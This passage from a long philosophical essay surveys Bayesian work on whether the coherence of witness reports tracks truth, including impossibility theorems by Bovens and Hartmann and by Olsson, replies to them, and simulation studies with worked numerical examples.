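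Poston questions the framework itself in his replies. In *Coherence & Confirmation*, he recalls seeing an odd shadow in his two-year-old son's room and hearing the boy say something like "snake". He dismissed both, but when his six-year-old daughter later said it too, he searched the room and found a snake. Poston concludes that learning that reports agree can make a person revise their view that each one is irrelevant. He compares this to taking for granted that a coin is fair and then getting 723 heads in 1,000 flips. Someone who is completely certain that the coin is fair cannot learn otherwise by the usual rules of probability, so he suggests changing the rules. A simpler remedy is to be less than completely certain. Those flips would have convinced someone who started with even a one-in-a-billion suspicion that the coin was biased, and that suspicion would also have made each flip slightly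 relevant.

Poston's other reply uses Thagard's ECHO, in which a single report leaves the truthful and misleading hypotheses tied. When Poston models two agreeing reports, the hypothesis that both witnesses are truthful and independent satisfies 12 constraints, more than any rival. The hypothesis that two misleading witnesses colluded satisfies 11. The difference comes from added evidence that nobody observed any contact between the witnesses. Without that evidence the two hypotheses tie, so agreement alone does not make ECHO favour truthfulness over collusion. Poston's network also omits the hypothesis that the witnesses never met but were misled by the same thing.

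### What conditional independence demands

Two reports can be conditionally independent even if one gives reason to expect the other. In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston gives the example of a leak in the bathroom. If his son reports the leak, he has more reason to expect his daughter to report it, because there probably is a leak. Conditional independence requires only that, once he knows whether there is a leak, his son's report should not change how likely he thinks his daughter is to report one.

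Direct copying is the most obvious way for this to fail. Olsson notes that even a small influence of one witness on another weakens the effect of agreement, though it doesn't cancel it. Suppose each witness, acting independently, would assert a claim 50% of the time if it were true and 5% if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 10. The claim's prior probability is 0.01, and the second witness may simply repeat the first.

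| Chance that the second witness copies | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.09 |

A 10% chance of copying has such a large effect because independent witnesses rarely agree on a falsehood. If the first witness asserts a false claim, the second has only a 5% chance of independently asserting it too, and the possibility of copying raises this to 14.5%.

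Witnesses can also share an error without meeting. If two people read the same newspaper article and repeat what it said, their agreement can be no better evidence than the article. Two doctors with the same training may make the same mistake about an unusual case, and so may AI models trained on much the same text. Separating witnesses before questioning them prevents further collusion but does not change what they learned beforehand.

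Dependence between witnesses can make their agreement stronger evidence. The two witnesses who stood side by side were more convincing together than two unconnected witnesses would have been (0.90 against 0.50), because if one had seen the thief, so had the other. Dependence weakens agreement as evidence when it makes the witnesses more likely to make the same mistake.

### When unanimity lowers confidence

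If reports could share a fault, more agreement can make a claim less probable. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated this effect for police line-ups. In experiments with staged crimes, witnesses identified the culprit 52% of the time when the culprit was in the line-up, and 80% of witnesses picked someone when the culprit was absent. Dividing that 80% among the six people in the line-up gives an innocent suspect a 13% chance of being chosen.

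The researchers then added a small chance that the line-up itself was biased, for example because the suspect was the only person who fitted the description. They assumed that in a biased line-up every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. With a prior probability of guilt of 50%, their model gives these probabilities of guilt when every witness picks the suspect:

| Witnesses, all of whom pick the suspect | No line-ups biased | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
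|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 13 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 51.9% |

If 1 line-up in 100 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks below 95%, at three unanimous witnesses. With thirteen, it is barely above the prior. Fair line-ups very rarely produce thirteen identifications in a row, even of a guilty suspect, so the line-up was almost certainly biased, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt.

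Some disagreement among the witnesses can make guilt more probable. In the same model, the probability of guilt is 99.6% if only six of ten witnesses pick the suspect, compared with 58.5% if all ten do. A biased line-up would hardly ever produce four dissenters, and six of ten witnesses would hardly ever pick an innocent suspect from a fair one.

Unanimity lowers confidence here only because witnesses agree more reliably in a biased line-up than in a fair one with a guilty suspect. If witnesses always recognised the culprit in fair line-ups and always picked the suspect in biased ones, adding witnesses would never reduce the probability of guilt, which would level off at 99%. Suspicion of unanimous witnesses therefore makes most sense when honest witnesses would often disagree, as they do about strangers' faces, and little sense when they would be expected to agree, as a crowd would about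 whether it is raining.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant in a capital case if the judges all voted to convict. An ordinary capital case had 23 judges. The researchers use error rates estimated for modern juries, and assume that 1 trial in 100 was biased and that each judge in a biased trial had a 95% chance of voting to convict. They calculate that the probability of guilt after a unanimous vote is then only about 59%. They conclude that the rule had a sound statistical basis, though they acknowledge that judges talk to one another and that the exact figures are unlikely to be right. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, which is that the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

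### One source asked many times

When one source answers the same question repeatedly, the same habits, training and misinformation affect every answer. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, Huemer contrasts two witnesses who independently assert A with one witness who asserts it twice, and writes, "You don't get more justification merely by repeating yourself!" This is true of a witness whose answer never varies, but if the answers vary, repetition can help by averaging out the random part of the error.

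Suppose a scale reads 3 kg too heavy and also has a random error of about 2 kg in each weighing. Averaging 100 weighings reduces the random error to about 0.2 kg, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. The average is still about 3 kg too heavy, and close agreement between sets of 100 weighings does not reveal this.

The more often a source is asked the same yes-or-no question, the clearer it becomes which answer the source tends to give, whether or not that answer is correct. If the source has a 70% chance of answering correctly each time, the majority of 11 answers is right 92% of the time. If it has only a 40% chance, the majority of 11 is right 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 only about 2%.

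Stable errors also limit how much evidence repetition can provide. Suppose that a source always affirms true claims. It also affirms 5% of false claims every time someone asks, and each of the others 20% of the time, at random. One affirmation has a likelihood ratio of 4.2, two in a row have 11.4, and three have 17.4, but no number of them can raise the ratio above 20. After many repetitions, nearly all the false claims that the source has affirmed every time are self-consistent errors, wrong answers that it repeats with the same meaning each time.

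The same limit appears in computing, in an example from Gunn and colleagues. Cryptographic programs often need to know whether a very large number is prime. The Rabin-Miller test always passes a prime, and each round has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing a number that is not prime. In theory, 64 rounds reduce the risk of accepting such a number to 2<sup>−128</sup>, or about 3 in 10<sup>39</sup>. But a memory error can change a single bit of the program so that it accepts every number. The researchers estimate the chance of this at 2.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> for a program that has been in memory for a month. If p is the chance of such a fault and k is the number of rounds, then:

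chance of accepting a number that is not prime = 4<sup>−k</sup> × (1 − p) + p

After about 21 rounds, the memory error is the larger risk, and more rounds on the same machine cannot bring the total risk below p. Error-correcting memory can bring it below p by making memory errors less likely.

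## Proofs that no measure of coherence tracks truth in general

In 1994 the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely to be true. Schippers (2015), in *The Problem of Coherence and Truth Redux*, quotes their example of a detective who suspects a Mr. Dunnit of murder. She believes that he had a motive, that several credible witnesses claim to have seen him do it, and that another credible witness claims to have seen him two hundred miles away at the time. Then she finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the last witness mistook for him. Her beliefs now fit together much better, but the probability that they are all true has fallen, because she has added new beliefs that could be false.

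The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a simpler case. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly, since most birds can fly. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both can be true. The three claims are more coherent than the original two, but they cannot be more probable, because the original two are true whenever all three are.

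This argument leaves out the evidence that Jane, Carl and Rick provide by speaking. A hearer should use all the available evidence, and so should consider how probable the claims are given the reports, including Rick's new one. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson showed in 2002 that a larger and more coherent set of claims can be more probable given its reports than the smaller set is given its own.

Suppose that Tweety is one of 100 zoo animals: 2 penguins, 1 ostrich, 47 birds that can fly and 50 mammals that cannot. Each speaker is ten times as likely to make their report if it is true as if it is false. Jane's report that Tweety is a bird therefore reduces the weight of the mammals from 50 to 5, and Carl's report that Tweety cannot fly reduces the weight of the flying birds from 47 to 4.7. The flightless birds keep their weight of 3 out of a total of 12.7, so the probability that both reports are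 true is 0.24. Rick's report that Tweety is a penguin then divides the weight of everything except the penguins by ten. The penguins now have 2 out of 3.07, so the probability that all three reports are true is 0.65. Before anyone spoke, all three claims were less likely to be true together (0.02) than the first two were (0.03).

Trenton Merricks had given a different reply in 1995, asking whether coherence makes particular beliefs more probable, rather than the whole set. For instance, the detective's belief that Dunnit is guilty may well become more probable when she learns about the twin. Schippers finds that no existing measure of coherence guarantees such an increase for particular beliefs either.

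### What a truth-conducive measure would have to do

A coherence measure is truth-conducive if, other things being equal, a set of reports with a higher score is always more probably true, given that the sources have made those reports. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, sets out the conditions for a fair test:

- The reports are conditionally independent.
- Each report has individual credibility.
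- The witnesses in the two sets are equally reliable.

The theorems assume that the witnesses are independent, credible and equally reliable, because without these conditions the test would be too easy to fail. Copied or worthless reports can agree perfectly without being evidence, and two excellent witnesses whose claims fit together badly may deserve more belief than two poor ones whose claims fit well. Neither fact would count against a measure that worked whenever the conditions held, but the theorems prove that measures fail even then.

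### Bovens and Hartmann's three witnesses

*An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann 2006) looks for two sets of claims where the set more likely to be true changes as the witnesses become more reliable. A coherence measure has to rank the sets by their contents, which stay the same, so whichever set it ranks higher will be the less likely one at some level of reliability.

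Their numbers fit an example with two robberies. In the first, one of twenty equally likely suspects robbed a museum, and three witnesses each report one feature of the robber, such as a beard. In the second, someone else robbed a bank, and the police again have twenty equally likely suspects and three reported features.

| Features that a suspect has | Museum suspects | Bank suspects |
|---|---|---|
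| All three | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly two | 6 | 4 |
| Exactly one | 2 | 14 |
| None | 11 | 1 |

All three reports about a robbery are true only if the robber is the one suspect with all three features. The prior probability of this is 0.05 in both cases.

Let p be the probability that a witness reports a feature if the robber has it, and q the probability that they report it if the robber lacks it. The ratio x = q/p is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so x is 0.1 if each report has a likelihood ratio of 10. Let a0, a1, a2 and a3 be the prior probabilities that none, exactly one, exactly two and all three of the claims are false. These are 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.55 for the museum, and 0.05, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.05 for the bank. The probability that all three claims are true, given the reports, follows in four steps.

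1. If all three claims are true, the probability of getting all three reports is p × p × p, because the witnesses are independent.
2. Each false claim replaces one p with a q. The probability of the reports is therefore p²q with one false claim, pq² with two and q³ with three.
3. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that all the claims are true is a0p³ / (a0p³ + a1p²q + a2pq² + a3q³).
4. Dividing the top and bottom by p³ gives the final formula:

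probability after the reports = a0 / (a0 + a1x + a2x² + a3x³)

| Likelihood ratio of each report | x | Museum reports all true | Bank reports all true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

With good witnesses, the most likely error is that exactly one of them is wrong, because two or three errors together are very unlikely. Six museum suspects have all but one of the reported features, compared with four bank suspects, so the museum reports are less likely to be true. With poor witnesses, two errors together are more likely, so the fourteen bank suspects who have only one of the features become serious alternatives.

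The overlap measure gives the museum reports a score of 1/9 and the bank reports 1/19, so it ranks the museum reports higher. This is wrong if the likelihood ratio is 10. A measure that ranked the bank reports higher would be wrong if the ratio were 2. People usually turn to coherence because they do not know how reliable their sources are. In these cases, they could know exactly how well each story fits together and still be unable to tell which was more probable.

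Bovens and Hartmann show how to build such examples from larger sets. They start with a set of more than three claims and remove a small probability, 3d, from the case in which exactly k claims are false, where k is any number from 2 to two less than the size of the set. They add d to the case with one fewer false claim and 2d to the case with one more. The sum at the bottom of the formula then changes by d × x<sup>k−1</sup> × (1 − x) × (1 − 2x). This change is positive if x is below 0.5 and negative if x is above it, so the ranking of the old and new sets reverses at a likelihood ratio of 2.

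Pairs of claims are easier to rank than larger sets. If two pairs have the same prior probability of both claims being true, the pair less likely to contain exactly one false claim is more probable at every level of reliability. The overlap measure always ranks such pairs correctly. If the joint priors differ, which pair is more probable can depend on the level of reliability.

Bovens and Hartmann conclude from this that four plausible ideas about coherence cannot all be right: it depends only on probabilities, it belongs to whole sets of claims, any two sets can be ranked by it, and more of it means a higher probability of truth, other things being equal. They compare the result to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining voters' preferences meets a few reasonable conditions. They would give up the idea that any two sets can be ranked.

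### Olsson's two witnesses

Olsson's proof needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. Like the witnesses to the stolen painting, each may have seen what happened or may be guessing, and the hearer does not know which. Olsson calls this a basic Lewis scenario, after C. I. Lewis. Its assumptions are:

- Each witness is completely reliable with probability r and otherwise completely unreliable, and this does not depend on whether the claim is true.
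- A reliable witness makes the report if the claim is true and never makes it if the claim is false.
- An unreliable witness makes the report with probability h, the prior probability of the claim, whether or not the claim is true.
- The reports are conditionally independent.

The assumption about unreliable witnesses fits a witness who picks a suspect at random. If there are 100 equally likely suspects, the probability that the witness names a particular one is 0.01, which equals the prior probability that this suspect is guilty.

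If the claim is true, each witness makes the report with probability r + (1 − r)h, and if it is false, with probability (1 − r)h. Bayes' theorem then gives:

probability after both reports = (h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

The table shows this probability for three priors and three levels of r. The last column gives the prior at which the probability is lowest, r/(1 + r).

| Probability that a witness is reliable | Prior 0.01 | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.5 | Result is lowest at a prior of |
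|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.44 |

When r is 0.2, agreement on a very improbable claim is more convincing than agreement on a moderately improbable one. Two witnesses who were guessing would rarely hit on the same very improbable claim, so agreement on one suggests that the witnesses are reliable. A claim with a prior of 0.5 also ends up fairly probable, because it was quite likely to be true anyway. When r is 0.01, agreement can't do much to persuade the hearer that the witnesses are reliable, and the posterior rises with the prior. When r is 0.8, the posterior falls as the prior rises over the same three values.

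In this scenario, h is the only feature of the contents that can vary, so any coherence measure must base its score on h. Olsson proves that a truth-conducive measure would have to give every value of h the same score, starting with the case of priors below 0.5.

1. Suppose that a measure gives two priors below 0.5 different scores.
2. If the lower prior has the higher score, choose an r so small that the lowest point of the curve lies below both priors. The curve rises from there, so the claim with the higher prior is more probable after the reports, and the measure is wrong.
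3. If the higher prior has the higher score, choose an r so close to 1 that the lowest point lies above both priors. The curve falls until it reaches that point, so the claim with the lower prior is more probable, and the measure is wrong again.

A truth-conducive measure must therefore give all priors below 0.5 the same score. It would fail if it gave some prior of 0.5 or more a higher score than these, because the curve approaches 1 as h approaches 0, so a claim with a small enough prior would still be more probable after the reports. It would also fail if it gave that prior a lower score, because the curve's lowest point lies at a prior below 0.5, and a small enough r would make a claim with that prior less probable after the reports despite its higher score.

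Shogenji's measure gives two identical claims a score of 1/h, so the theorem rules it out. The theorem does not rule out the overlap measure, because that measure gives complete agreement a score of 1 whatever the prior. But the overlap measure therefore gives every case in the table the same score, so it cannot help a hearer tell them apart, even though their probabilities run from 0.04 to 0.999. The museum and bank examples show that it is not truth-conducive for claims that differ.

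### How the two results differ

In Bovens and Hartmann's proof, the hearer already knows how reliable the witnesses are, so their agreement does not change the hearer's opinion of them, whereas in Olsson's proof it does. Olsson at first thought this difference made Bovens and Hartmann's result irrelevant to Lewis, who was interested in witnesses of uncertain reliability, but the two had argued in their book that the result extends to such cases.

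The proofs also differ in what they hold fixed. Bovens and Hartmann fix both the reliability of the witnesses and the prior probability that all the claims are true. Olsson fixes only the probability that each witness is reliable, and his proof depends on varying the prior, so his cases are not fair comparisons by Bovens and Hartmann's standards. But their proof concerns particular pairs of sets of claims, while his covers every pair of priors for two agreeing witnesses. Olsson considers the two results logically unrelated.

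The theorems prove only that, for any measure of coherence, a higher score does not always go with a higher probability of truth. A measure could fail this standard even if it were right nearly every time. Coherence can still support truth, since in every cell of the table above the two agreeing reports make the claim more probable than it was, and the museum and bank reports also raise the probability of their contents. Huemer (2006), reviewing Olsson's *Against Coherence* under the same title, separates two of the book's conclusions: high coherence cannot secure a high probability of truth, and greater coherence does not in general imply a greater probability of truth, even with other things equal. Both are compatible with coherent reports often being good evidence.

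### Scoring the troublesome sets as equal

A measure could avoid ranking the museum and bank reports wrongly by giving them the same score. Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, recommend this for every pair of sets whose order by probability reverses. Bovens and Hartmann assume that equally coherent sets must be equally probable, other things being equal, but a coherentist need not accept this. Olsson makes the same objection to Bovens and Hartmann's proof.

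But giving one pair of sets equal scores forces equal scores on other pairs. Suppose that the bank suspect with none of the reported features had two of them instead. This adds a close rival to the suspect who has all three, so the bank reports become less probable at every level of reliability. But the order of the altered bank reports and the museum reports also reverses, at a likelihood ratio of 11. The measure must therefore give the museum reports the same score as both the original and the altered bank reports. It then cannot distinguish the two versions of the bank case, although the original is always more probable. Longer chains of this kind connect all sets of three claims with the same joint prior, apart from limiting cases such as three equivalent claims. A measure that avoids refutation in this way is therefore almost useless for comparing such sets.

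Bovens and Hartmann's own solution is to say that some sets of claims cannot be ranked by coherence, but Meijs and Douven compare two sets that are hard to dismiss as impossible to rank. One is BonJour's set of unrelated claims about the chair, the electrons and the day of the week. The other consists of the claims that a bird is black, that it is a crow and that it has a lifelong mate. Meijs and Douven choose probabilities that make the claims about the bird support one another and give both sets the same joint prior. Almost anyone would call the claims about the bird more coherent, yet at some levels of reliability the unrelated claims are more probable.

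Meijs and Douven reply to Olsson that a measure may reasonably give the same score to every case of complete agreement, as Branden Fitelson and Bovens and Hartmann think it should. Schippers adds that Olsson's theorem could even count in favour of that view. Olsson answers that witnesses often do say the same thing, and that a hearer then needs to know how much to believe them. His answer limits the practical value of Meijs and Douven's position but does not refute it, because they claim only that more coherence means more probability.

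### Changing what is held equal

Meijs and Douven also suggest holding the prior probability of each claim equal, rather than the probability that all the claims are true. They knew of no counterexample under this condition but had no proof that none existed.

Counterexamples exist. Suppose police have twenty equally likely suspects for a theft from a factory. Two suspects have all three reported features, nine have exactly two and nine have none. For a theft from a harbour, also with twenty equally likely suspects, one has all three features, two have exactly two and seventeen have exactly one. The features can be distributed so that each applies to eight suspects in both cases, which gives every claim a prior of 0.4. Both the overlap measure and Shogenji's measure then rank the factory reports as more coherent. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 2, the factory reports are more likely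 to all be true (0.26 against 0.16), but if the ratio is 10, they are less likely to be (0.69 against 0.73).

Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, proposes conditions that exclude such cases. He argues that what should be held equal depends on the measure. The denominator of Shogenji's measure is the product of the claims' separate priors, which Shogenji calls their total individual strength and wants to hold equal. Adding Bovens and Hartmann's condition would also fix the numerator, so every set would get the same score. Schupbach therefore drops their condition and holds three things equal: the total individual strength, the reliability of the witnesses, and the probability of receiving all the reports.

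With these conditions, Shogenji's measure is truth-conducive. For n independent witnesses, Bayes' theorem gives:

probability after the reports = P(all true) × p<sup>n</sup> / P(all the reports)

Since p and the probability of the reports are the same for both sets, the result is proportional to P(all true). Shogenji's score is also proportional to P(all true), because the total individual strength is the same. The set with the higher score must therefore also have the higher probability.

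Stefan Schubert objected that these conditions leave no room for coherence itself to vary. In *The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions*, Schupbach (2015) answers with examples in which it does. In one, each witness makes a report 75% of the time if it is true and 25% if it is false. The first pair of claims has priors of 0.5 and 0.5, and the second has priors of about 0.29 and 0.87, so the product of the priors is 0.25 for both pairs. The probability of receiving both reports is also 0.25 for both pairs, but the prior probability that both claims are true is 0.25 for the first pair and 0.17 for the second. The first pair therefore has a higher score on Shogenji's measure (1 compared with 0.68) and is more likely to be true after the reports (0.56 compared with 0.38).

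Olsson would reject Schupbach's conditions for another reason. He allows a comparison to hold something equal only if fixing it does not limit how coherence can vary, and fixing the total individual strength does limit how Shogenji's measure can vary. Schupbach replies that this rule would spoil ordinary research. Smoking influences what people eat, but someone studying whether diet affects lung cancer should still compare smokers with smokers. He admits that a study can also hold too much equal. A study of whether depression affects body weight should not hold diet equal, since depression may affect weight by changing what people eat. The right rule lies between these extremes, and Schupbach does not claim to have found it.

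The more things a comparison holds equal, the easier it is for a measure to pass, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that coherentists could make coherence truth-conducive by definition. Schippers makes a similar complaint about Shogenji's original defence, which held only total individual strength equal. Schupbach's result is open to the same charge. Under his conditions, it amounts to the claim that claims which were more probable together beforehand remain more probable after equally surprising reports. The result is also of little use to a hearer who cannot judge the sources' reliability, because the probability of receiving the reports depends on it.

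### Whether contents alone settle coherence

Both proofs assume that the coherence of a set of reports depends only on their content. Huemer, who calls this assumption the Content Determination Thesis, questioned it in 2011. If it is false, the reliability of the witnesses could affect coherence as well as probability. The museum reports could then be more coherent than the bank reports when witness reliability is low and less coherent when it is high, which would match how the two sets rank in probability.

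Olsson replies that this would remove one of the clearest ideas in the coherence theory, that coherence is a property of what the witnesses say. It would also defeat the purpose of looking at coherence, because a hearer who did not know how reliable the witnesses were could not work out how coherent their reports were.

Gregory Wheeler questions both the assumption of independence and the thesis about contents. The assumption is unrealistic for many sources, but dropping it does not make a measure based on contents alone track truth. The agreement of the two witnesses who stood side by side at the painting theft was stronger evidence than the agreement of two equally credible but unconnected witnesses who made the same claim. Any measure based only on contents must score the two pairs equally. A coherentist who wants coherence to depend on how the witnesses are connected must therefore give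 up the thesis about contents too.

### Coherence without a probability formula

The theorems apply to formulas that use probabilities, but Olsson suspects that they also limit theories of explanatory coherence. Paul Thagard found that translating between his explanatory networks and probabilistic ones is possible in principle, though not simple, and Olsson suspects, without proof, that what is impossible in one framework is impossible in the other. Thagard himself doubts that anyone can measure how coherent part of a network is, because this depends on everything that competes with that part. He extends this doubt to claims such as that Darwin's theory is more coherent than creationism.

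Meijs and Douven suggest reversing the order of explanation and using coherence to explain judgements of probability. People often find it easier to say whether a story hangs together than how probable it is, and they may use the first judgement to make the second. Coherence would then be a good guide to truth if people who judged this way tended to be right, which is an empirical question that no theorem about measures can settle. Meijs and Douven think such judgements could explain an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. After reading a short description of a woman called Linda, more than 80% of participants ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". If this explanation is right, judging by coherence led most participants to a ranking that the probability axioms forbid.

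## Weaker links between coherence, truth and reliability

The theorems rule out a measure of coherence that is always right, but a fallible guide can still be useful. Angere (2007), in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification*, argues that coherence is a defeasible indication that reports are true, meaning that further information can override it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found in computer simulations that, for almost every established measure, the set with the higher score was usually also the more probable one, though some measures did better than others.

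Angere (2008), in *Coherence as a heuristic*, compares the coherence measures as rules of thumb for a hearer with incomplete knowledge. When the hearer knows very little, all the measures work about equally well, including the crudest, the prior probability that all the claims are true. Their performance differs more as the hearer learns more.

The scenario from Olsson's proof shows how much the kind of case can matter. In it, two witnesses agree on one claim, and two equally reliable witnesses agree on another. Shogenji's measure always gives the higher score to the claim with the lower prior. After the testimony, that claim is more probable than the other exactly when the probability that a witness is reliable exceeds the square root of the product of the two claims' prior odds. For priors of 0.01 and 0.1 the threshold is only 0.03, and for priors of 0.1 and 0.5 it is 0.33. If both priors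 are above 0.5, the claim that Shogenji's measure scores higher always ends up less probable.

If both claims have priors below 0.1 and every level of reliability is equally common, the measure is right at least 89% of the time. If priors are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, with reliability still evenly spread, the measure is right only about 27% of the time, and a hearer would do better to pick the claim with the higher prior. A hearer who relies on coherence "in most cases" therefore needs some idea of which priors and levels of reliability are common.

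### Hartmann and Trpin's simulations

In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) ask how well coherence separates sets of claims that are entirely true from sets that contain a falsehood. They also propose a new measure of coherence, which they motivate with an example of two parties. Mr A and Ms B are both likely to attend the first party, but she is less likely to go if he does (60% rather than 90%). Both are unlikely to attend the second, but she is more likely to go if he does (50% rather than 10%). For each party, one witness reports that he went and another that she did.

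The overlap measure gives the reports about the first party the higher score, 0.55 against 0.26, although his presence there makes hers less likely. Hartmann and Trpin correct this by comparing the overlap with what it would be if the claims had the same separate probabilities but were independent:

new measure = overlap / overlap if the claims were independent

The first party now scores 0.93 and the second 4.2. For two claims, a score above 1 means that they support each other.

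Each run of the simulation created 5 to 100 possible worlds with random probabilities and picked one as the actual world. It then created 2 to 7 random claims, each true in some of the worlds. Every claim came with a piece of evidence that was true in the actual world and made the claim more probable, though the claim could be false. The researchers compared only sets of claims that had the same prior probability of all being true.

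They measured performance by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true set scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. They tested four measures, all versions of overlap, and all did better than guessing, with averages between about 0.56 and 0.72. Even the best measure therefore gave the false set the higher score in more than a quarter of comparisons. The measures did not differ significantly for pairs of claims. For larger sets, the new measure and a more complicated one did best, but the more complicated one requires more than 1.7 billion overlap calculations for a set of twenty claims.

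Hartmann and Trpin conclude that coherence is "likely to be our best available guide to truth" when more direct evidence is unavailable and true evidence supports each of the claims. They point out that fairy tales are highly coherent, so they required true evidence for every claim to give the claims some connection to reality. A hearer who cannot check a source usually cannot tell whether that requirement is met. The simulation also did not compare coherence with other guides, such as a source's past record, so it supports calling coherence a useful guide more than calling it the best one.

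In a related simulation, Trpin and Justin let agents filter new evidence by its effect on the coherence of their beliefs. The filter made the agents' beliefs more stable in noisy environments by protecting them from random misinformation. Such a filter catches random errors more easily than errors with a common cause, because random errors seldom fit together.

### How much coherence adds to a single belief

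A different kind of result concerns what a hearer learns from the bare fact that someone's beliefs are coherent. Roche, in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, considers a hearer who knows that a person holds a certain belief and knows nothing about how reliable that person is. He argues that learning that the person's beliefs are coherent should make the hearer more confident in that belief:

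1. Support runs in both directions. If the truth of the belief makes it more probable that the person's beliefs are coherent, then their coherence makes the belief more probable.
2. The truth of the belief makes it more probable that all the person's beliefs are true, since one false belief would rule this out.
3. Beliefs that are all true must be consistent, so the truth of the belief makes consistency more probable.
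4. Coherence requires consistency, so the truth of the belief also makes coherence more probable. By the first step, coherence therefore makes the belief more probable.

The third and fourth steps need extra assumptions, because one claim can support a second, and the second a third, without the first supporting the third. If a playing card is a heart, it is more likely to be red, and if it is red, it is more likely to be a diamond, but a heart cannot be a diamond. Roche assumes, among other things, that for a person with at least one false belief, the truth of the belief in question does not make consistency less likely. This is plausible when the hearer knows nothing else about the person. It could fail for someone whose false beliefs fit together, because a true belief might conflict with the others.

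The increase can be very small, since nothing in the proof sets a minimum. In Roche's first example, coherence raises the probability of a belief from 0.28 to 0.50, but consistency alone raises it just as much. In his second, the probability starts at 0.26, and consistency raises it to 0.48 and coherence to 0.50. A referee asked about having a prime number of beliefs that are consistent, and Roche found that this seems to raise the probability of a belief too. He concludes that coherentists should not take much comfort from his result. The result also does not imply that more coherence is better than less, which is the claim that the theorems refute.

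### Agreement as evidence about the witnesses

Erik Olsson and Stefan Schubert proposed in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* (2007) that coherence might be better evidence of the sources' reliability than of their claims' truth. They call a measure of coherence reliability conducive if a higher score always means a higher probability that the sources are reliable. In the most basic case, many measures are not reliability conducive except in a trivial sense, but Shogenji's measure and several others are.

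Suppose, as in Olsson's proof, that two independent witnesses each have a 0.2 chance of being reliable and otherwise guess. A single report doesn't change the chance that the witness who gave it is reliable. If one of ten suspects is guilty, for example, a reliable witness and a guesser each have a 10% chance of naming any particular suspect.

A second report changes this. Let r be the initial probability that a witness is reliable, and s the two claims' coherence score on Shogenji's measure.

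1. Both witnesses are reliable with probability r². They then make their reports only if both claims are true, which has the probability P(A and B).
2. If at least one of them is unreliable, the probability of getting both reports is P(A) × P(B).
3. Bayes' theorem, after dividing top and bottom by P(A) × P(B), gives:

reliability after both reports = r(1 − r + rs) / (1 − r² + r²s)

This always rises with s, so Shogenji's measure ranks any two such pairs of reports correctly if r is the same for both. The table gives the results when r is 0.2.

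| What the two witnesses report | Shogenji's measure | Probability that each witness is reliable | Probability that both claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same claim, with a prior of 0.01 | 100 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The same claim, with a prior of 0.1 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| The same claim, with a prior of 0.5 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Claims that contradict each other | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

Agreement on a claim with a prior of 0.5 is little evidence that the witnesses are reliable, since two people guessing would often agree on it. Yet after the agreement, that claim is still more probable than the one with a prior of 0.1. A coherence measure that tracks the witnesses' reliability can therefore misrank the probability of their claims.

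The link to reliability also fails in general. Schubert (2012) proves in *Is coherence conducive to reliability?* that no measure of coherence is reliability conducive in every case. The thefts from the factory and the harbour illustrate how the link can fail with three witnesses.

If each witness starts with a 0.5 chance of being reliable, the average chance after the reports is 0.55 for the factory witnesses and 0.45 for the harbour witnesses. If they start at 0.9, the order reverses, with 0.906 for the factory and 0.916 for the harbour. As with the museum and the bank, when good witnesses err, they are most likely to be wrong about just one feature. The factory has nine suspects who fit exactly two reports and two who fit all three, while the harbour has two who fit exactly two and one who fits all three. Because the order reverses, a measure that ranks the two sets by their contents alone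 will be wrong at one of the two levels of reliability.

Reports can also be about reliability. Schubert and Olsson (2012), in *On the Coherence of Higher-order Beliefs*, imagine two witnesses who say that Jones committed a crime, a third who says that the first is reliable and a fourth who says that the second is. These reports seem to support one another, but a measure based only on their contents shows no support between Jones's guilt and the first witness's reliability, because the two are independent before anyone has spoken. Once the first witness has accused Jones, that witness's reliability would guarantee his guilt. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.1 and the witness has a 0.2 chance of being reliable, the accusation raises the probability of guilt to 0.28, and learning that the witness is reliable would raise it to 1.

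Schubert and Olsson think such cases cast doubt on how widely the impossibility theorems apply, because coherence here depends on who said each thing as well as on what was said. This creates another difficulty for coherentists, since people would need considerable insight into matters outside their own beliefs to know whether those beliefs are coherent.

### Evidence that coheres for a hypothesis

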